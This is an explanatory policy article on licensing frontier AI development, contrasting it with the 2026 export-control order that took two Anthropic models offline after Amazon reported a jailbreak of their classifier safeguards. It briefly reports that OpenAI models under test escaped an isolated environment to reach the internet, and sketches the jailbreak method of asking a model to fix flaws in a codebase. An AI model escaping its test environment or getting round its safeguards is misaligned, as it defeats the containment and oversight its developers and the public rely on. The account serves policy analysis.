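# Licensing frontier AI development: the alternative to export controls, and whether labs may use their own unreleased models

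## Training, release and internal use, and what a licence can cover

Under proposals to license frontier AI, a company would need a public authority's permission before it trains, uses or releases a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Governments already license new medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors in roughly this way. The US Congress has passed no such law for AI, though several bills from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of one. In June 2026, however, the executive branch used export-control law, which governs the transfer of technology to foreign countries and foreign persons, to force the developer Anthropic to take two models offline. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the Trump administration's wider control over new models as "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime",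 without explicit authority from Congress.

Two of the bills take very different approaches. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban artificial superintelligence, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and require any company that builds or sells advanced AI to have a charter from that department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, relies instead on disclosure, outside audits and emergency orders. It was still awaiting a committee hearing in September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

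### The life of a frontier model

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a model into hardware, training and deployment, and a government could require a licence at each stage. The developer first needs thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, which it owns or rents from a company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. A law could require a licence for the data centre or for moving the chips. The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require a licence to export certain chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a domestic version, in which only developers who submit to oversight may accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

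The next step is pretraining. The model starts with random numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model can predict the next fragment of text across data close to the whole internet. Whoever holds the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. A licence for the training run would fit this step, and Belfield describes how one might be introduced in stages. Developers would at first only notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. Eventually they would wait for approval, as scientists do before some high-risk biological experiments. He expected few applications, since in 2024 only a handful of companies could carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. One difficulty is that the regulator would have to judge a forecast, because the model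 would not exist yet.

In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer modifies the model's behaviour and adds to its abilities, for example by rewarding good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that experts once expected pretraining to use about 99 percent of the computing power spent on training. By mid-2025 industry observers estimated that post-training used 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to rise. A licence that covered only the pretraining run would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

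During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point. Training runs routinely fail, and engineers restart them from an earlier checkpoint. Each checkpoint is also a model that somebody can run, so a licence for "the model" has to specify which versions it covers. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem for emergency orders. Unless the order provides otherwise, an order against one model also applies to any model the developer makes from it by fine-tuning, compression or merging. It also applies to later models whose training draws in substantial part on the first model's outputs.

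Safety testing overlaps with training, release and internal use. Smith would make licences conditional on tests at regular intervals during training, before deployment, and continuously afterwards. A separate licence to run tests would make little sense, but a licence for the developer or the training run could set security conditions for testing. Those conditions matter even before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and reached the internet, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

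Once a version works well enough, the company's own staff can use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. They expect the most advanced systems to exist inside the company first, and think that a growing number may never be released. A licence for internal use would cover these unreleased models, which a licence for release would not. It could also distinguish between purposes, for instance by allowing safety testing without approval but requiring approval for research on more capable models.

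Many developers then offer a limited preview to selected outsiders. Whether a preview counts as release depends on how the law is written. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview for paying customers therefore counts as deployment, unlike one for outside testers. If the preview is confidential for security reasons, the developer may delay publishing its report on the model, as long as it gives the report to the Commerce Department by the time the preview starts.

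A developer can release a model generally either by selling access through a service, which it can later switch off, or by publishing the weights, which nobody can recall once other people have copied them. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, each qualifying model would need its own approval before deployment, on top of the company's authorisation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

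By this time the developer may well be training the successor and using the current model to write code, generate training data and run experiments, which is automated AI research. A licence for the successor's training run would apply only after the current model had done much of this work. A law could instead require permission to use the current model for this research, or impose a fixed waiting period after training during which the company may not use the model for research on its successors.

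These permissions can be combined in several ways. Smith mentions a single licence that a developer must obtain before starting and keeps only while it meets the conditions. He also describes separate licences for separate firms. In his example, Microsoft would hold one for its data centres, and OpenAI would hold one to train a model there and another to deploy it. A third design requires a licence only for deployment but makes it depend on how safely and securely the developer trained the model. Under this design, a company that breaks the training rules faces no licensing consequence until it wants to release a model.

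### Who has to prove what

A licensing regime is a law that forbids a stated activity until a public authority permits it, on published conditions. The applicant has to show that it meets the conditions. If the regulator does nothing, the activity stays illegal. Belfield applies this to training runs directly: where regulators cannot be assured that the risks are low enough, the run should not happen. The Sanders–Casar bill takes the same default further. Its pause on advanced AI would begin at once and end only when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, so a Congress that never funded the department would leave the pause in force indefinitely. (A drafter could also reverse the default inside a licensing law, by treating an application as granted once the agency misses a deadline.)

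Several other kinds of rule can resemble licensing. A duty to disclose leaves the company to decide whether to go ahead. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish its risk assessments and their results no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model, but nobody would have to approve them. The bill would also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse it. Registration would carry a fee, and the penalty for not registering would be $10,000 a day.

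The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework. The very largest would also have to retain an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the framework is good enough, for internal use as well as release. The Commerce Department would license these organisations, so the Act's licensing regime covers evaluators rather than developers. A bad report would not by itself stop a model. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary would decide what to do.

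Liability applies after harm has occurred. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. If a developer's failure to take that care caused such harm, the attorney general could have sought money from it. The state would have had to prove its case in court, and the developer could have continued its work until then.

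A power to block is the closest thing to a licence, since either can result in a company being forbidden to release a model, but it requires the government to act to stop the model rather than the developer to get permission. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it. If officials issue no order, or let one lapse, the developer may proceed. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer's position is weaker in court, where a judge may set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

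Anthropic's draft bill would make blocking harder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could act only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on another variant, which combines a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care.

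Some proposals fall in between. S. 2938, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Like a licensing regime, the bill would prohibit deployment by default, but it would require only compliance with the programme, which appears easier to meet than a requirement that officials find the model safe.

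When a regulator is slow or understaffed, a licence requirement makes the developer wait, while a power to block leaves the public exposed to any risks the regulator has not yet examined.

### Which developers and models a law covers

Few of these proposals are meant to cover every AI company, so each needs a threshold. The most common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Belfield concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after deploying it. A developer can estimate compute in advance. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The Sanders–Casar bill sets its threshold at 10^25. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so the lower threshold would cover a model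 that is now far from the frontier.

Compute thresholds can also miss highly capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model released in September 2024, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this type improve when they use more computing power while answering, and a count of training operations leaves that out. The count is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include a failed run that engineers had to repeat, or the computing power used to produce artificial training data. They also ask what should happen when a covered model produces a more efficient design and the developer then trains a successor that stays under the threshold.

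The new department's secretary could adjust the Sanders–Casar threshold as the technology advances, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. They could therefore exempt ordinary models that cross a threshold as computing gets cheaper, but could not cover dangerous models that better methods keep below it.

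Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on the company, for example on its yearly spending on AI research. Baker Botts describes a similar approach in Anthropic's framework, which covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that an early draft of Obernolte's legislation also set a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act defined a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

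Any such test misses a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply. The FRONTIER Act has another gap because it joins its criteria for a large developer with "and". A lab that spent billions but sold nothing, because it kept its models for itself, would not count as large. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it, but it would not have to file the regular reports on risks from internal use, which the bill requires only of large developers.

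Tested capability is the most direct measure and the hardest to apply. The ban in the Sanders–Casar bill uses it, covering any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, words the first test differently and includes a system that only matches human performance across "a broad range" of domains. A regulator would have to decide which domains count and which people to compare the system with, and would know whether it met the test only once it existed. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of such testing was in its infancy, and that leading developers were still finding new abilities in models they had already deployed.

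Different kinds of licence apply to different steps in developing and using a model. Below, "needed" means a company could not lawfully take the step without that licence, "terms" means conditions in the licence could govern the step, and a dash means the licence does not apply to the step.

| Step | Developer licence | Training-run licence | Internal-use licence | Release licence | Hardware licence |
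|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the chips | terms | terms | – | – | needed |
| Pretraining | needed | needed | – | terms | terms |
| Later training and checkpoints | needed | terms | – | terms | terms |
| Safety testing | terms | terms | terms | terms | – |
| Internal use | terms | terms | needed | – | – |
| Limited preview | needed | – | – | needed, if the law counts a preview as release | – |
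| General release | needed | – | – | needed | – |
| Training the successor | needed | needed | needed, if the current model does the research | – | terms |

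## The June 2026 order that shut off two Anthropic models

By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration was already influencing who could use one of Anthropic's models, without any formal procedure. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept it from the public but gave it to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, to strengthen their own defences under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 companies, for a total of around 120 organisations, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The White House objected, citing security and a lack of computing power, The Next Web reported in *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not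 a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios's *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The White House may not have had the legal power to refuse, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, but Anthropic complied anyway. The refusal seems to have been temporary. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos by early June.

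### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which it could choose with officials. The release to partners may come well before any public release. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so dangerous knowledge of biology would not make a model covered.

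Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), worried instead that the review windows and the partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

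### Four days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, almost two months before the framework was due. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and block them. When a request is blocked, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A jailbreak, a way of getting past such safeguards, could in principle give any customer the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners.

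It is uncertain whether the government had agreed to the launch, and the two accounts cited here both come from Anthropic's side. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified officials several times and they did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, in a story that Dawn carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

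On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that his researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. He also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter immediately imposes an export licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees, as Mayer Brown explains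 in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. By about 10 p.m. customers had lost access to Fable.

The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but to keep serving them Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for everybody. The NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, was among the users affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill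 Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that a control on Anthropic's own foreign staff might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials intended the order to take Fable off the market for Americans too, and knew that Anthropic could comply in no other way. The sequence of events supports this, because officials turned to export law after Anthropic declined their request to withdraw the model altogether.

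### Two accounts of one jailbreak

The government had serious grounds for concern. Anthropic itself had judged Mythos too risky for wide distribution, and Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported that it had bypassed those safeguards. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that the administration would lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

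In his letter, Lutnick named a more specific danger, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bessent had worried since the spring about AI-powered attacks on the financial system. One official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps for a few weeks. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, delay gave attackers more time to use it, which was a reason to stop access before finishing the investigation.

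Anthropic described the same jailbreak as trivial in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It added that outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

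On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had left out. By then Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested reproduced the exploit, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5.

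The main factual dispute is whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic has the better evidence on this. It made the comparison itself, but Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, gave no technical details.

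Officials still had reason to be alarmed at first. A credible company had warned them, and they could not have established in an afternoon that the exploit was so ordinary. Anthropic had also conceded that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company produced a fix within three weeks, though it could hardly have done so in the 90 minutes it says it had. The fix is a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

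The two sides also disagree about what Amodei refused. Sacks described a choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model. The Anthropic source said the government cited a "national security threat" and gave no further details. If so, the company could not have known what to fix. Nobody seems to dispute that Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Critics also suspected retaliation. In March, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities, as Rozenshtein noted. But the warning came from Amazon, not the Pentagon. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration,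 concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and talks continued for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of about 100 trusted partner organisations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the clearance also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and these partners. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, thus came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users one by one.

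On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. Fox Business printed his wording in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic made four commitments when it announced the reversal:

- It would give designated officials expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, so that they could test both before a broad release.
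- It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It would set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for government tests.
- It would work with the government and competitors towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it requires and how easily others could find it. If such a scale had been agreed by June, the two sides would at least have had a common way to argue about Amazon's report.

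Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the 26 June letter recorded a commitment to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models but gave no details. It is therefore hard to know whether the government required the four public commitments in return for the reversal, or whether it required anything else. Amazon declined to discuss its dealings with the government, and Axios did not name the other companies that called.

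The legal reasoning also has two gaps, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries but restricted all foreign nationals, and he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

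### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June, the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna. It had planned to open them to the public straight away. At the government's request, it offered them only to a small group of partners, as it says in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these partners, around 20 companies. OpenAI says only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

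OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. It had accepted the preview as the quickest route to a wide release. On 8 July, twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

The restriction covered both OpenAI's flagship and its cheaper models. Terra, the mid-priced model, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. OpenAI has not explained why the cheaper models had to wait.

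### Was this licensing without a statute?

The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that the administration has created a licensing regime. It argues that the administration's steps amount to one together, though none does alone, because the administration now determines which standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank stresses that a president could abuse this power, for example by secretly approving one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's.

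Officials' statements support part of this. One told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6 fits that rule fairly well, since OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with the April version of Mythos on ExploitBench, a test of cyber capabilities. The restraint on OpenAI also makes it harder to explain the whole policy as a grudge against Anthropic. Officials had complained that Anthropic failed to respect the June executive order, according to AInauten's *They screwed us*, which summarises another Axios report. If so, they were treating a voluntary scheme as mandatory before its framework existed.

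In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy explains how a scheme like this can become compulsory without a change in the law. Customers value early access, and the government helps choose who gets it, so a developer that stays out gives up a commercial advantage. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Given what happened to Anthropic, Reddy thinks a lab is unlikely to decline to take part and bet that officials would not escalate.

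The Center for American Progress calls the June controls a stark contradiction of the executive order's promise not to create a licence. This overstates the legal conflict. The promise protected developers less than a quick reading would suggest, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section of the order authorises, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Lutnick acted under one of those laws, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

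A better objection is that labs could still release models without a permit unless the government stepped in. Anthropic lawfully launched Fable 5 without one, and the government had to act to stop it, so it was using a power to block models. A licence requirement followed, but it applied to only two models, for 18 days. OpenAI was under no published order. It held back its models because officials asked, and the Anthropic episode had shown what refusing could lead to.

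For a company deciding whether to launch, an informal request backed by that kind of threat may work much like a licence requirement, but without the usual protections. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the conditions and can usually challenge a refusal. Here the threshold was secret, and the executive order expressly creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. For this reason, Transformer called the June version the worst form of licensing, although it thinks some form may be necessary. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a power to block unsafe models only days before the letter, but the company objected on similar grounds and asked for a transparent process set out in statute.

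"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how the two companies behaved in June and July, but it describes the law poorly. The term also applies only to control over release. None of these steps required permission to train a model, and they affected internal use only through the bar on Anthropic's foreign staff.

### Government review since August

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on 4 August. CBS News reported the completion in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, citing an official who gave no details. Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing, although the order had told agencies to design the framework with developers. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already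 under way.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. They argued that secrecy favours the largest labs, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House had not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

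The administration's public policy then became more permissive. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord under which the companies promise internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 3 December officials met the signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to set dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board reviews by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones reported from that meeting involves government approval before a model is released.

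Federal testing has become less visible. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which has a budget of $10 million a year, had stopped publishing its safety reports by August. In the autumn it was asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that América TeVé carried as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

The accord is evidence against the prediction that the June practice would become a permanent permit system. But it is voluntary and leaves the Commerce Department's export powers in place, and companies know the department has used them once. There seems to be no public account of how officials reviewed the frontier models released in the autumn, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers still wait for government approval.

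## How export controls differ from a licensing law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Lutnick used against Anthropic, lets the President control exports, their onward transfer abroad and some American help to foreign military programmes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Officials developed these rules for goods, blueprints and software that are handed over or sent abroad. Most of the legal doubt about the June order arises because a customer who types a question into a model on an American server receives none of these.

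### From the statute to the letter

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover every item in the United States and every item of American origin anywhere in the world, with exceptions such as published information and software. A covered item needs a licence only if another rule requires one, usually an entry on the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 items, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The requirement can also depend on the item's intended use, for example when an exporter knows that somebody will use it to build missiles.

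There must also be an export, such as sending something out of the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* also covers deemed exports, which it defines as releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. "Technology" means information necessary to develop or use an item that the regulations cover, such as the design of a controlled machine. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing. Object code, the finished form of a program that a computer runs, does not count for deemed exports. A foreign engineer in California may therefore run a controlled program whose source code her employer could not show her without a licence.

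Lutnick based his "is informed" letter to Anthropic on § 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for specific exports if there is an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach military intelligence in certain countries. According to HSF Kramer (2026), BIS had already sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China. Anthropic would need an "individually-validated license", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which means that BIS would approve transfers case by case.

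Lutnick also relied on a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether he had followed the act's interagency and public-notice process for such technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### What part of a model the law reaches

A control on the weights is the easiest to defend, because sending a copy of them abroad is plainly an export. Giving a foreign employee access to them is probably also a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review. A company might reply that weights are closer to object code, since nobody can read them, in which case showing them to a foreign colleague in San Francisco would not count as a release. But customers of a paid service never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would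 not have cut off Fable's foreign customers.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had already put the weights of the most advanced models on the Commerce Control List, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. The rule set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, including fine-tuning, which BIS believed no existing model met. It required a licence for exports to every country, with a presumption of denial for all but a favoured group. It exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less compute than the most powerful published one, so its coverage would have shrunk as open models grew.

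The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, but BIS formally rescinded it only on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The entry on weights was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and he relied on other provisions. Now that the entry has been removed, the control list has none specifically for frontier weights. A company needs a licence to send them abroad only if a more general rule applies, such as the one on military intelligence, or if BIS sends it a letter requiring one.

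Dangerous answers are a harder case. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's output could itself be "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The company would clearly release that information by sending it to a foreign user. This argument supports filtering dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off every foreign user, the government would have to show that the filters do not work, which was the point in dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help build.

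The most far-reaching part of the June order was its restriction on all remote use, and BIS's past statements count against that restriction. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions on cloud computing. In 2009 BIS wrote that a company renting out computing power does not export what its customers make with it. In 2011 it added that the provider needs no deemed-export licence for foreign technicians who can see customers' data. In 2014 it wrote that letting people use an application online, without downloading it, is not an export of software. These opinions depend on their facts, and BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules, but ordinary use of Fable fits the third fairly closely.

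The best argument for the government's position is distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving people access to it starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. And because distillation takes so many questions, it would justify limits on bulk users more easily than a ban on everyone who isn't a US citizen or green card holder.

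Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model is not a release. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and whether access counts as a release remains an open question.

### The bill to cover remote access

Five months before the letter, the House voted to create a power over remote access that its members believed BIS lacked. It passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Act was aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips they may not buy, in data centres outside China. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, said in the debate that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional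 Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on such chips remotely.

These statements count against the Commerce Department, but the speakers had chips in mind, and courts give limited weight to later legislators' views of an older law's meaning.

The Remote Access Security Act would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce decides that this could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The text names no countries, although one cosponsor told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. It is also not limited to chips or to foreigners who are abroad. A Canadian in Ohio who uses a model on a server in Virginia would seem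 to be covered, so the bill would have given the June order a much firmer basis. It was still before the Senate in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it.

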